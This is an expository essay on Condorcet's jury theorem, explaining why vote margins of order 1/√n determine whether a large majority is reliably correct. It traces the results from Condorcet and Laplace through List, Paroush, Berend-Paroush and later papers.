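# How vote margins of order one over root n decide whether a large majority vote is correct

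## The question and the arithmetic of a close majority vote

Jury theorems are mathematical results about how often a group reaches the right decision by voting, and how this changes with the group's size. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest one in 1785. Political theorists still use it to argue that crowds are wise, because if each person is only slightly better than chance at judging a question and enough people vote, the majority will almost always judge it correctly.

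The number of voters needed to make a majority reliable rises steeply as the right option's surplus shrinks, where the surplus is its expected share of the vote minus the share it needs to win. When n people vote independently, chance moves the vote share by an amount of order 1/√n. If the surplus is many times larger than that, the majority is almost surely right. If the two are of similar size, the majority is right with some probability short of certainty, and this remains true in larger electorates if the surplus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

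### The model and Condorcet's theorem

Suppose n people vote on two options, with n odd so that there are no ties. One option is right, and which one depends on the state, a fact that the voters cannot observe (in a trial, whether the defendant committed the crime). Each voter has the same probability of choosing the right option, called the voter's competence, and whether one voter chooses correctly does not affect the probability that another does. We write competence as 1/2 + e and call e the edge, so a voter with competence 0.51 has an edge of 0.01.

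Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, list five assumptions behind Condorcet's result. Voters are independent, they are equally competent, they decide by simple majority, they choose between exactly two options of which one is correct, and each option is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one. (The last assumption is unnecessary if voters are equally competent whichever option is correct.) Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with each added pair of voters and tends to 1 if competence is between one half and 1, but falls and tends to 0 if competence is below one half.

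The limit has a short proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sketches. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles at the voters' competence as n grows. Competence exceeds one half, so eventually the share does too. (The steady rise along the way takes a harder combinatorial argument.)

That proof works only if competence stays fixed as the electorate grows. Suppose instead that competence falls towards one half, perhaps because people in a large electorate have less reason to study the question. The vote share still approaches competence, but competence also approaches the threshold of one half, and the law of large numbers is not enough to determine which gap shrinks faster. That depends on the size of the vote share's fluctuations around competence.

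### From the vote share to a probability

Count a correct vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A single vote then has mean 1/2 + e and variance (1/2 + e)(1/2 − e), which is 1/4 − e². Variances of independent votes add, so the total over n voters has variance n(1/4 − e²), and dividing the total by n to get the vote share divides the variance by n². The share of correct votes therefore has

mean = 1/2 + e

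standard deviation = √((1/4 − e²)/n) ≈ 1/(2√n)

where the approximation drops e², which is tiny when the edge is small. With a hundred voters the standard deviation is five percentage points. With ten thousand it is half a point. Averaging does suppress luck, but only at the rate of a square root, and it suppresses only the luck that voters do not share.

Now compare this with what the right option has in hand. Its excess vote share is the share it can expect minus the share it needs to win. Under simple majority, with everyone equally competent, that is just e. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the standardised excess, which measures the surplus in units of luck:

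e ÷ 1/(2√n) = 2e√n

When n is large the vote share follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, very closely. The function Φ(z) is the probability that a normal quantity comes out no more than z standard deviations above its mean. The curve is symmetric, so Φ(z) is equally the probability that the quantity falls no more than z standard deviations below its mean. And the majority is right precisely when the vote share does not fall short of its mean by more than the excess. So

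probability of a correct majority ≈ Φ(2e√n)

Φ has no simple formula, so people look up its values in tables such as *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, from NIST, the US standards agency. That table lists the area between 0 and z, to which the reader adds 0.5. Φ equals 0.5 at z = 0 and rises quickly, to 0.84 at one standard deviation, 0.977 at two and 0.9987 at three. A negative edge makes z negative, so a group that is right with probability 0.977 at an edge of 0.01 is right with probability 0.023 at an edge of −0.01.

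The normal approximation is more accurate in small groups than one might expect. The exact probability is a sum of binomial terms, one for every possible winning count from (n + 1)/2 up to n. For three voters with competence p, the sum is p²(3 − 2p), which is 0.648 at p = 0.6. The normal formula gives 0.635. At 101 voters with competence 0.51, the exact and approximate values agree to three decimals. An odd n helps because the dividing line n/2 then lies halfway between the largest losing count and the smallest winning one, which is where the continuity correction for whole-number counts would place it.

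Here is that same competence of 0.51 at four sizes of electorate.

| Voters | Standard deviation of vote share | Standardised excess | Probability of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 1,001 | 0.016 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 10,001 | 0.005 | 2.00 | 0.977 |
| 100,001 | 0.0016 | 6.32 | about 0.9999999999 |

A majority vote of a hundred such voters is barely more likely to be right than a single voter. With a fixed edge, the risk of error eventually falls exponentially as the number of voters grows, so a hundred thousand voters get it wrong only about once in eight billion votes. Most of the improvement comes between a thousand and ten thousand voters, where the standard deviation of the vote share drops from larger than the edge to half of it.

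Solving the formula for n gives n = (z/2e)², the number of voters needed for a standardised excess of z. Halving the edge quadruples that number. For a 0.977 chance of being right, z = 2 and so n = 1/e². This means 10,000 voters at an edge of 0.01, 40,000 at 0.005 and a million at 0.001.

### The critical scale

Accuracy depends on e and n only through the product e√n, so it stays the same when the edge e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If e = c/√n for some constant c, the standardised excess is 2c for every n, and the probability of a correct majority tends to Φ(2c) as n grows.

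| c | Standardised excess | Limiting probability of a correct majority | Competence at 10,000 voters | Competence at 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5025 | 0.50025 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.977 | 0.51 | 0.501 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.9987 | 0.515 | 0.5015 |

An excess vote share of order 1/√n is the critical scale. If the excess is c/√n, the accuracy of a large majority vote rises smoothly from 1/2 towards 1 as c increases from zero. The scale is critical because, as n grows, accuracy tends to 1 if the excess shrinks more slowly than 1/√n and to 1/2 if it shrinks faster.

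Let e = n^(−a), where a larger a means a faster decline. The standardised excess is then 2n^(1/2 − a). If a is below 1/2, the excess grows without limit and the majority's accuracy approaches 1, even though each voter's accuracy approaches 1/2. If a is exactly 1/2, the excess stays at 2 and the majority's accuracy stays at 0.977. If a is above 1/2, the excess shrinks towards zero and the majority's accuracy approaches 1/2.

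Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the favourable case in a more general form: it is enough that the average edge times √n grows without bound, however slowly. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, have all three cases, for elections in which people may stay at home. They take the difference between the two vote totals, divide its mean by its standard deviation, and apply Φ. The limit is 1, a constant in between, or 1/2. (Their proof sketch prints the last limit as 0, a slip, since Φ(0) = 1/2 and the theorem itself has it right.)

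These are limits, and when a is near the boundary, accuracy can be far from its limit even with many voters. For a = 0.6, where the limit is 0.5, the same as a coin flip, accuracy is about 0.90 with a hundred voters, 0.79 with ten thousand and still 0.69 with a million. No real electorate would be large enough to bring it down to 0.5.

When the edge e shrinks faster than 1/√n, the growth of √n can't make up for it, and the majority's accuracy tends to one half. The vote still amplifies each voter's edge. When the standardised excess 2e√n is small, Φ is close to a straight line with slope 0.4, so accuracy exceeds one half by about 0.4 × 2e√n, or 0.8·e·√n. Arrhenius and Markström give the exact slope in the limit. Near even competence, group accuracy rises √(2n/π) times as fast as individual competence, and √(2/π) is 0.798. In the example with a million voters and a = 0.6, each voter has competence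 0.50025 and the majority's accuracy is 0.69.

The factor of 0.8√n comes from the chance that a single vote decides the outcome. Making one voter slightly more competent helps the group only when the other n − 1 votes split evenly, which makes that voter pivotal. When each voter is right about half the time, the chance of such a split is about 0.8/√n; for 101 voters, it is 0.0796. If all n voters become slightly more competent, the benefits add up, and the group's chance of being correct rises by about n × 0.8/√n = 0.8√n times the increase in each voter's competence.

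In one of Arrhenius and Markström's committee problems, each member's edge shrinks faster than 1/√n as the committee grows. The committee has a fixed budget of study time, and a member's edge is proportional to the time that member gets. If one person given all the time has an edge of e, then each of n people sharing it equally has an edge of e/n, which is the case a = 1. Their majority beats a coin by 0.8·(e/n)·√n, or 0.8e/√n. That is worse than the lone expert, and it gets worse as the committee grows. While edges are small, members of a large committee would have to learn roughly √(πn/2) times as fast as the lone expert to do better, which is more than four times as fast for a committee of eleven. Arrhenius and Markström conclude that a crowd on a fixed time budget gains nothing from its size alone, and that its members have to learn from one another.

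### Excess vote share and lead

Papers on this subject use "margin" to mean either the excess vote share or the lead, which is the winner's share minus the loser's. If the right option's expected share is 51 percent under simple majority, its excess vote share is 0.01, but its expected lead is 0.02 because the other option's expected share is 49 percent.

The lead is twice the excess, but its standard deviation is also twice as large, 1/√n instead of 1/(2√n), because a vote that switches sides changes the lead by two votes. The factor of two therefore cancels when each is divided by its standard deviation. With 10,001 voters at competence 0.51, the expected lead of the right option is about 200 votes, with a standard deviation of about 100, which gives the same standardised excess of 2 as before. The factor does not cancel when an author writes only that the margin is 1/√n. The majority is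 then right with probability 0.84 if the margin means the lead, and 0.977 if it means the excess.

Under other voting rules, an option can trail in expected votes and still be likely to win. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the excess expected vote share against the threshold set by the rule. In its running example, 20 people vote on a stricter pandemic policy, which needs at least 12 votes to pass. Suppose the policy would be a mistake and rejection can expect 9 votes. Rejection is then two votes behind in expectation, but it is still the likely winner because its expected share is 45 percent and its threshold is 40 percent, an excess of 0.05. Accuracy depends on this excess. The √n scale barely changes, since the standard deviation of the vote share is 0.49/√n near a 60 percent threshold, compared with 0.50/√n near an even split.

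Meir and Ghalme use "margin" for the expected lead among those who turn out, and they describe an electorate whose margin settles at the critical scale on its own. The cost of voting varies from person to person, and each supporter of either option votes only if that cost is no greater than their guess at the chance that their vote will matter. In one version the guess is 1/(m√n), where m is the expected lead and n the expected turnout. If the lead widens, the guess drops and people with higher costs stay home, which narrows the lead again. As the population grows, the stable outcome approaches the cost level at which the two camps turn out in equal numbers.

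In the worked case that level is 0.6. The last person to vote has a voting cost close to 0.6 and a guess close to the same value, so 1/(m√n) ≈ 0.6 and m√n ≈ 1.67. Since m√n is the standardised excess, the lead divided by its standard deviation, the better option's chance of winning tends to Φ(1.67), about 0.95. Even in an arbitrarily large population, the worse option wins roughly one such election in twenty.

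## From 1785 to the 1980s: voters with a fixed edge

Condorcet wrote a 191-page introduction to the 304 pages of mainly mathematical argument in his *Essai sur l’application de l’analyse à la probabilité des décisions* (1785), hoping to win over readers who might otherwise have given up. According to Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet’s 1785 Essai*, the book remains one of the most cited and least read works on voting. Condorcet repeats throughout that the competence of the voters matters more than anything else about how a vote is organised.

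Condorcet expected voters' competence to fall as an assembly grew. "A very numerous assembly cannot be composed of very enlightened men," he wrote, in a passage that the political theorist Christian List quotes in *What is special about the proportion?* (2003). He thought that the members of such an assembly would be right less than half the time on many questions, and that adding more of them would make a wrong decision more likely. His theorem assumes fixed competence, so it does not account for this decline.

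Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the first formal proof of Condorcet's theorem in 1812. Siméon Denis Poisson (1835), in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements, principalement en matière criminelle*, credited Condorcet with the first attempt to calculate the probability that a judgment is right, then built his own theory of jury verdicts. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, write that more than a hundred years passed between Poisson's work and the next serious interest in the question. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, rediscovered Condorcet's contribution and described it in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958). By the early 1980s, researchers in several disciplines were proving new versions of the theorem.

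### How quickly error disappears

With a fixed edge, the theorem's conclusion looks very safe. Grofman and colleagues point out that a majority of thirteen voters with competence 0.8 is right more than 99 percent of the time. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a general guarantee. For n independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

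Votes counted as 1 or 0 fit this description, and the majority is wrong only if the share of correct votes falls short of its expected value by at least the edge e. So

probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2ne²)

For 101 voters with competence 0.6, the exponent is 2 × 101 × 0.01 = 2.02 and the bound is 0.133. The true error, found by adding up the binomial terms, is 0.021, about a sixth of the bound. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it holds for any independent quantities between 0 and 1. But the bound falls quickly, since each additional hundred voters multiplies it by 0.135. At 1,001 voters it is about two in a billion, while the true error is about eight in a hundred billion.

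At the critical scale, though, where e = c/√n, 2ne² equals 2c², so the bound is the same for any number of voters.

### Voters of unequal competence

Real voters differ in competence. Owen and colleagues proved that if the voters' average competence stays at a fixed level above one half, the majority in a large enough group is almost surely right, however competence is distributed around the average. If the average stays at a fixed level below one half, the majority is almost surely wrong.

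In small groups, the distribution of competence can matter a good deal. Suppose one of three voters is always right and the other two are each right with probability 0.28. Their average competence is 0.52, but their majority is right with probability only 0.4816, because the two poor judges outvote the good one whenever both are wrong. Conversely, two voters with competence 0.72 and a third who is always wrong average 0.48, but their majority is right with probability 0.5184.

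To prove the theorem, Owen and colleagues worked out which way of dividing a fixed total of competence among the voters makes the majority least reliable. When the average edge exceeds roughly 0.4/n, or about 0.004 for 101 voters, equal division does. Unequal voters then do at least as well as equal voters with the same average, and Condorcet's original theorem already covers equal voters. Voters who are nearly always right or nearly always wrong add little random variation to the vote share, so inequality reduces that variation. This helps a group whose expected share is comfortably above one half.

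Owen and colleagues remark that a proof from Chebyshev's inequality, which is older and weaker than Hoeffding's, would be far from straightforward. The proof from Hoeffding's inequality takes one line. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent votes but not equally competent voters, so the bound exp(−2ne²) still holds when e is the average edge.

Neither inequality is much use when average competence is exactly one half, where the limiting accuracy can lie anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61, depending on how competence is distributed. The lowest value occurs when (n − 1)/2 voters are always right and each of the other (n + 1)/2 is right with probability 1/(n + 1). The first group is one vote short of a majority, so the decision is wrong only if everybody in the second group errs. That probability tends to exp(−1/2), about 0.61. Swapping right and wrong gives the highest value.

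### What a result shows about the majority

A judge reading a verdict knows how the votes fell and wants to know whether the majority is right, which is the reverse of the problem the jury theorem solves. Condorcet treated the guilt or innocence of the accused as an unknown cause and the vote as its observed effect, then applied Bayes's theorem, the rule for inferring causes from their effects.

Suppose h voters favour an option, k oppose it, and everyone has competence p. If the option is right, the probability of this result is p^h(1 − p)^k times the number of ways to choose the h supporters. If the option is wrong, the supporters are the ones who erred, and the probability is (1 − p)^h p^k times the same number. Divide the first by the second and the number of ways cancels, leaving

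(p/(1 − p))^(h − k)

If the two options were equally likely to be right beforehand, this ratio gives the odds that the majority is right. It depends on the difference in votes, m = h − k, but not on the size of the electorate, because each opposing vote exactly cancels one supporting vote.

List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, illustrates this with two juries. One has twelve members and votes 12 to 0, and the other has a thousand and votes 507 to 493. The larger jury is more likely to be right because its margin is 14 votes and the smaller jury's is 12, although most people would trust the unanimous jury more. With competence 0.6, each vote of margin multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by 1.5, so the odds are about 130 to 1 for the small jury and 290 to 1 for the large one.

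Condorcet's formula starts from even odds, and List's first correction is to put the prior odds back in:

odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (p/(1 − p))^m

The correction can be large. Suppose each juror is right with probability 0.6 and a court wants to be 99 percent sure of guilt. If the court starts from even odds, a majority of 12 votes for guilt is enough. If it starts from the probability that a randomly chosen member of the public committed the crime, say one in a thousand, it needs a majority of 29. Even a unanimous vote by a jury of fewer than 29 would then not justify a conviction, but 315 votes for guilt on a jury of 600, or 52.5 percent, would.

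If a voting rule is meant to make us equally sure each time that the decision is right, then under Condorcet's model it should require a fixed difference in votes rather than a fixed fraction. Amending Germany's constitution, however, requires two-thirds majorities. In the Bundestag, the lower chamber, that meant a difference of 134 votes when it had 402 members in 1949, and 224 votes when it had 672 in 1994. List notes that a fixed fraction may still be defensible for other reasons, such as protecting minorities.

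For opposed votes to cancel, jurors must also be equally good at recognising guilt and innocence. Suppose that jurors vote to convict 60 percent of the time when the accused is guilty and 30 percent of the time when the accused is innocent. A vote to convict doubles the odds of guilt, but a vote to acquit multiplies them by 4/7, so a pair of opposed votes raises the odds by a seventh. In a vote of 112 to 100 to convict, the hundred opposed pairs alone multiply the odds by about 630,000. This is because the 53 percent vote to convict is much closer to the 60 percent expected for a guilty defendant than to the 30 percent expected for an innocent one.

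The formula can also fail when voters differ in competence, because a larger majority may then be less likely to be right. Grofman and colleagues consider two voters with competence 0.8 and a third who is always wrong. A two-to-one majority among these three is right with probability 0.67, but a unanimous vote is always wrong.

### When nobody knows the voters' competence

The formula needs a value for p, and the vote itself is evidence about p. If a thousand jurors had competence 0.6, about 600 of them should have voted the right way, with a standard deviation of about 15. A vote of 507 to 493 is six standard deviations away from that, which is reason to doubt the 0.6 before putting the odds that the majority is right at 290 to 1.

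Laplace had made this objection long before, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, first published in 1814. He compares a tribunal of 212 judges that condemns by 112 to 100 with one of twelve judges that condemns unanimously. Both majorities are twelve votes, but a hundred votes for acquittal suggest that the evidence was weak and the judges barely better than chance at reading it. Laplace therefore let competence take any value between one half and 1, all equally likely before the vote, and averaged over them. This gave a probability of error of about 1/5 for the large tribunal and 1/8192 for the small one.

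His answer has a simple equivalent. It is the probability that n + 1 tosses of a fair coin produce no more heads than there were votes in the minority. For the unanimous twelve, that means thirteen tosses without a single head. For a large and fairly close vote, the normal approximation gives

probability of error ≈ 1 − Φ(m/√n)

and 12/√212 is 0.82, which gives 0.21. So √n appears here too, this time as the yardstick for an observed result. Laplace concluded that neither a fixed difference nor a fixed fraction keeps the risk of error constant as a tribunal grows. With a fixed difference the risk rises, and with a fixed fraction it falls. By the approximation above, a difference proportional to √n would keep it roughly steady. A vote of 60 to 40 and a vote of 5,100 to 4,900 both carry a risk of about 0.023.

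Poisson objected that Laplace's formula makes a seven-to-five jury verdict equally reliable whatever sort of people the jurors are. He also objected that the formula ignores any presumption of guilt before the vote. Defendants in a French criminal court had already been arrested and indicted, and Poisson thought this alone made them more likely guilty than not. List made the same correction 167 years later.

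Laplace assumed that competence is never below one half. Without that assumption, a large electorate's vote count indicates how far average competence is from one half but not in which direction, as Robert Goodin and David Estlund (2004) show in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*. If a large electorate of independent voters splits 60 to 40, the law of large numbers implies that average competence is close to 0.6 or close to 0.4. The majority is almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second.

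Goodin and Estlund still think the two values are useful, because people can ask which is easier to believe. After a 70 to 30 vote, someone inclined to trust their fellow citizens may find it incredible that those citizens are right only 30 percent of the time on such a question. After a 51 to 49 vote, competence of 0.49 is no harder to believe than 0.51. Landslides can therefore be more persuasive than narrow wins, though for a reason outside Condorcet's formula. Sometimes neither value is credible. The US Senate approved the Gulf of Tonkin resolution almost unanimously, and Goodin and Estlund infer that the senators were relying on the same false account from President Johnson instead of judging independently.

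The inference also needs a big electorate. With a hundred voters, a 51 to 49 split could easily arise by chance, so it provides almost no information about competence. With a million voters, the same percentage split narrows competence to within about a tenth of a percentage point of 0.51 or 0.49, but choosing between the two is exactly as hard as before.

### When the percentage matters

List also looked for conditions under which the percentage would be the right thing to look at. Taking logarithms of Condorcet's formula, each vote of difference adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log odds that the majority is right. For the total to depend only on m/n, and so only on the percentage, each vote has to add k/n for some constant k. Solving for competence gives

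p = 1/(1 + exp(−k/n))

and List proved that no other relation between competence and jury size will do. For large n the edge is close to k/(4n). (List describes the decline as exponential, which is a slip.)

If k = 10, jurors have competence 0.70 in a jury of twelve and 0.525 in a jury of a hundred. With even prior odds, a vote of exactly two-thirds to convict makes guilt 96.6 percent likely in either jury. But majorities this large become rare as juries grow. When the accused is guilty, at least two-thirds vote to convict about 72 percent of the time in the jury of twelve, but only about once in 400 trials in the jury of a hundred. The jury theorem also fails under simple majority, because an edge of order 1/n shrinks faster than the critical scale of 1/√n. The percentage voting to convict and the verdicts of large juries therefore cannot both be reliable.

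List leaves open whether competence ever falls in exactly this way, but he suggests that members of a larger jury may put in less effort, partly because each is less visible.

### The odds at the critical scale

An edge of c/√n lies between Condorcet's fixed edge and List's edge of order 1/n. When the edge e is small, ln(p/(1 − p)) is close to 4e, so a difference of m votes gives log odds of about 4em. With e = c/√n, this is 4c × m/√n. The evidence in a result then depends on the difference measured in units of √n, as it did for Laplace, and not on the difference alone or the percentage alone.

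In a typical election, the right option can expect to be ahead by 2en votes, with a standard deviation of about √n. Substituting for m gives

log odds ≈ 8ne², with a standard deviation of about 4e√n

If the edge e is fixed, the log odds grow in proportion to n, and their chance variation becomes negligible by comparison. If e = c/√n, the log odds average 8c² with a standard deviation of 4c, for every n. The table compares a fixed edge of 0.01 with an edge of 1/√n, which are equal at ten thousand voters.

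| Voters | Expected difference, fixed edge | Log odds, fixed edge | Expected difference, edge 1/√n | Log odds, edge 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 votes | 8 | 200 votes | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 votes | 800 | 2,000 votes | 8 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 votes | 80,000 | 20,000 votes | 8 |

Log odds of 8 are odds of about 3,000 to 1, but the standard deviation is 4. A result one standard deviation below the expected one therefore gives odds of only 55 to 1, and at two standard deviations below, the vote is tied. With c = 1/2, even the expected result gives odds of 7 to 1. Goodin and Estlund express the intuition behind Condorcet's formula by asking how 10,000 people could be wrong. If the edge has shrunk to 1/√n, a difference of 20,000 votes among a hundred million voters is no better evidence than a difference of 200 among ten thousand.

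## 1998: how weak the edge may become as voters are added

Although a fixed average edge makes a large majority reliable, it is not enough for every voter to be better than a coin. Jacob Paroush, an economist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, showed this in *Stay away from fair coins* (1998) by constructing an endless line of voters who all have positive edges but whose majority is never more accurate than the first voter alone.

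### Better than a coin, but not by enough

The construction uses the best rule for counting votes when each voter's probability p of being right is known. The rule weights each vote by its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and adds up the weights on each side. If both options are equally likely to be right before the vote, the one with the larger total is more likely to be right. Shmuel Nitzan and Paroush derived these weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), as did Shapley and Grofman in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984).

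If one voter's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others, the best rule is to follow that voter and ignore everyone else. Simple majority therefore can't do better than that voter alone.

Paroush makes this happen in an electorate of any size. The first voter gets a weight of b₁ and the second a smaller weight b₂. The third gets half of the difference b₁ − b₂, the fourth a quarter of it, the fifth an eighth, and so on. However many voters join, the weights from the third onwards add up to less than b₁ − b₂, so all the weights after the first add up to less than b₁. Here is the construction with a first voter of competence 0.7 and a second of competence 0.6.

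| Voter | Weight | Total weight of voters 2 onwards | Competence | Accuracy of the majority so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.600 | (even number) |
| 3 | 0.221 | 0.626 | 0.555 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.737 | 0.528 | (even number) |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.792 | 0.514 | 0.647 |

The total in the third column rises towards 0.847 but never reaches it, so the majority's accuracy can never exceed 0.7. Its accuracy is in fact much lower, because the edges of all these voters add up to only about 0.41. The right option therefore gets on average about 0.41 votes more than half, whether a hundred people vote or a million, while chance moves the count by about √n/2 votes. Accuracy is about 0.53 with 101 voters and tends to one half as more are added. Paroush remarks that such a limit can't be ruled out in general, but doesn't note that it occurs in his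 own example.

His remedy is to assume a fixed ε > 0 such that every voter's competence is at least 1/2 + ε. The majority's accuracy then tends to 1. Condorcet's theorem proves this for an electorate in which everyone has competence exactly 1/2 + ε, and raising the voters one at a time to their true competence can't make the majority less accurate.

The same floor has to apply to every voter. Each voter in the table has a positive edge, but no positive number lies below all the edges in the infinite sequence. In his abstract, Paroush writes of the "necessity" of keeping competence away from one half, which is too strong. A few months later, he and the mathematician Daniel Berend showed in the same journal that competence can approach one half, provided it does so slowly enough.

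### The exact condition

Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, keep the voters independent but let their competences differ in any way at all. Their simplest result needs one mild assumption. They call a sequence of voters "reasonably balanced" if there are positive numbers δ and ε such that, once n is large enough, more than εn of the first n voters have a competence between δ and 1 − δ. In other words, some fixed proportion of the electorate is neither almost always right nor almost always wrong. For such voters,

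accuracy tends to 1 if and only if √n × (average edge) tends to infinity

The "if" direction already followed from Hoeffding's bound, which tends to zero whenever √n times the average edge grows without limit. The "only if" direction is new. An average edge that stays at or below the critical scale is not enough, whatever the pattern of competences.

Balance matters because it keeps the random variation in the number of correct votes on the order of √n. A voter with competence p adds p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, to the variance of that number. If at least a tenth of the voters have competences between 0.1 and 0.9, the average contribution is at least 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. The standard deviation is then between 0.095√n and 0.5√n, so the right option needs a surplus of many times √n votes to be safe.

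Without balance, a much smaller surplus can be enough. Suppose there are 1,000,001 voters, of whom 1,001 have competence 0.6 and the rest are split evenly between people who are always right and people who are always wrong. The last two groups cancel out, so the 1,001 decide the vote, and their majority is almost never wrong. The expected surplus is only 100 votes in a million. If the other 999,000 had tossed coins instead, the same surplus would have given an accuracy of 0.58.

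The general theorem covers such cases by dividing the surplus by the actual standard deviation of the count. Writing pᵢ for the competence of voter i, the quantity that has to tend to infinity is

(Σpᵢ − n/2) ÷ √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

This is the standardised excess again, now for voters of unequal competence. (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues used the same comparison in 2023 to test voting strategies.) If it tends to infinity, accuracy tends to 1. Otherwise, accuracy tends to 1 only if, for every large enough n, more than half of the voters are always right.

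Berend and Paroush give an example of this exception. The first voter is fallible, the next three are always right, and from then on voters who are always wrong alternate with voters who are always right. For any odd n from three upwards, the infallible voters form a majority, so the decision is always right. But the standardised excess doesn't grow. If the first voter decides by coin toss, it equals 2 for every odd n, for which the normal formula gives an accuracy of 0.977 instead of 1. The exception is a curiosity, because it requires voters with no chance of error. It also disappears if infinitely many voters have competences of at least one half but below 1, in which case the standardised excess alone determines whether the accuracy tends to 1.

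### Why the condition is sufficient and necessary

Sufficiency follows from Chebyshev's inequality, by which the probability that a random quantity lands at least d away from its mean is at most its variance divided by d². The majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls short of its mean by at least the expected surplus. So

probability of a wrong majority ≤ variance ÷ surplus² = 1 ÷ (standardised excess)²

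The bound is loose. At a standardised excess of 2, it allows an error probability of 0.25, while the normal approximation gives 0.023. It is still sufficient for the proof because it goes to zero as the standardised excess goes to infinity.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose the standardised excess does not tend to infinity. Then it is below some constant C for infinitely many values of n. If the total variance grows without bound as voters are added, each vote contributes a vanishing share of it, so the central limit theorem applies even though the voters differ. The count is then nearly normal, and at those values of n the majority's accuracy is at most about Φ(C), which is less than 1.

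In the remaining, unusual case, the total variance never exceeds some finite V, so later voters become nearly certain to be right or nearly certain to be wrong. The central limit theorem cannot be used here, so Berend and Paroush give a direct argument.

Suppose first that infinitely many voters have competences of at least one half but below 1, and that the expected surplus stays below C votes for infinitely many n. Pick r > 2(C + √(2V)) of these voters. The probability that all r err is positive and doesn't change as more voters join. Each contributed at least half a vote to the expected count, so if they all err, the expected count is more than √(2V) votes short of half. By Chebyshev's inequality, the majority then fails at least half the time, so its probability of error can't go to zero.

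If only finitely many voters are of this kind, there is a fixed positive probability that all the fallible voters err together. Only a majority of infallible voters protects against that, which explains the exception.

### Edges that decline from voter to voter

Suppose that the first people to join are the best informed, and that voter i has an edge of a·i^(−h), where a larger h means a faster decline. Berend and Paroush use edges of this form to show that competence can tend to one half while the majority's accuracy tends to 1. For h below 1, the first n edges add up to roughly a·n^(1−h)/(1 − h). Dividing by the standard deviation of the count, which is close to √n/2, gives

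standardised excess ≈ (2a/(1 − h)) × n^(1/2 − h)

If h is below 1/2, the expected margin divided by root n grows without limit and the majority's accuracy tends to one. At h = 1/2, the ratio tends to 4a and accuracy tends to Φ(4a). If h is above 1/2, the ratio shrinks to zero and accuracy tends to one half. For h of 1 or more, the formula for the sum changes, but the ratio still shrinks to zero. With a = 1/4, the first voter has competence 0.75 whatever the value of h.

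| Decline h | Accuracy, 101 voters | 10,001 voters | 1,000,001 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.9995 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

At h = 1/2, the newest voter's edge is a/√n, but the average edge is 2a/√n because earlier voters have larger edges. The limit is therefore Φ(4a). It would be only Φ(2a) if every voter had an edge of a/√n.

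### Competences drawn at random

Nobody can check the condition voter by voter for an infinite sequence of voters. In *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) instead asks how likely the condition is to hold if each voter's competence is drawn independently from some distribution. If the distribution has mean 1/2, the majority's accuracy almost surely fails to tend to 1.

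This happens because the edges are drawn with mean zero, so the sum of n edges behaves like a random walk and is typically of order √n, the critical scale. The chance variation in the number of correct votes is also of order √n. If competences are uniform between 0 and 1, the sum of the edges has a standard deviation of about 0.29√n, and the number of correct votes varies around its mean by about 0.41√n. The standardised excess of a large electorate is then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71. About two-thirds of such electorates have an accuracy between 0.24 and 0.76.

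The result depends on the mean being exactly one half, so it is less damaging to Condorcet than it sounds. With a mean of 0.501, the condition holds almost surely, and with 0.499 the majority almost surely becomes reliably wrong. Romaniega Sancho defends one half as the unbiased assumption before there is any evidence about the voters. But someone who knows nothing about the voters presumably doesn't know the mean either. If they think it is equally likely to be above or below one half, and rule out exact equality, they should give the theorem's conclusion a probability of one half, not zero. Romaniega Sancho also gets one half for voters who all share a single competence drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

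### Should near-random voters be kept from voting?

Paroush concluded from his example that democracies have reason to restrict who takes part in a decision, because people whose competence is close to one half "only introduce 'noise'" into it. He thought this might explain why children and patients in psychiatric hospitals can't vote, and why elders decide for what he called primitive tribes. He also thought it relevant to whether workers should share in management decisions and whether students should sit on academic committees. He offered no evidence of how competent any of these people are.

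Ben-Yashar and Zahavi (2010), in *The Condorcet jury theorem and extension of the franchise*, note that adding two voters who choose by coin toss to a group of better-than-chance voters always lowers the group's accuracy. The pair changes the outcome only when both vote against a majority of one. They are as likely to be both right as both wrong, but the correct side more often leads by one vote than trails by one, so the pair overturns more correct decisions than wrong ones.

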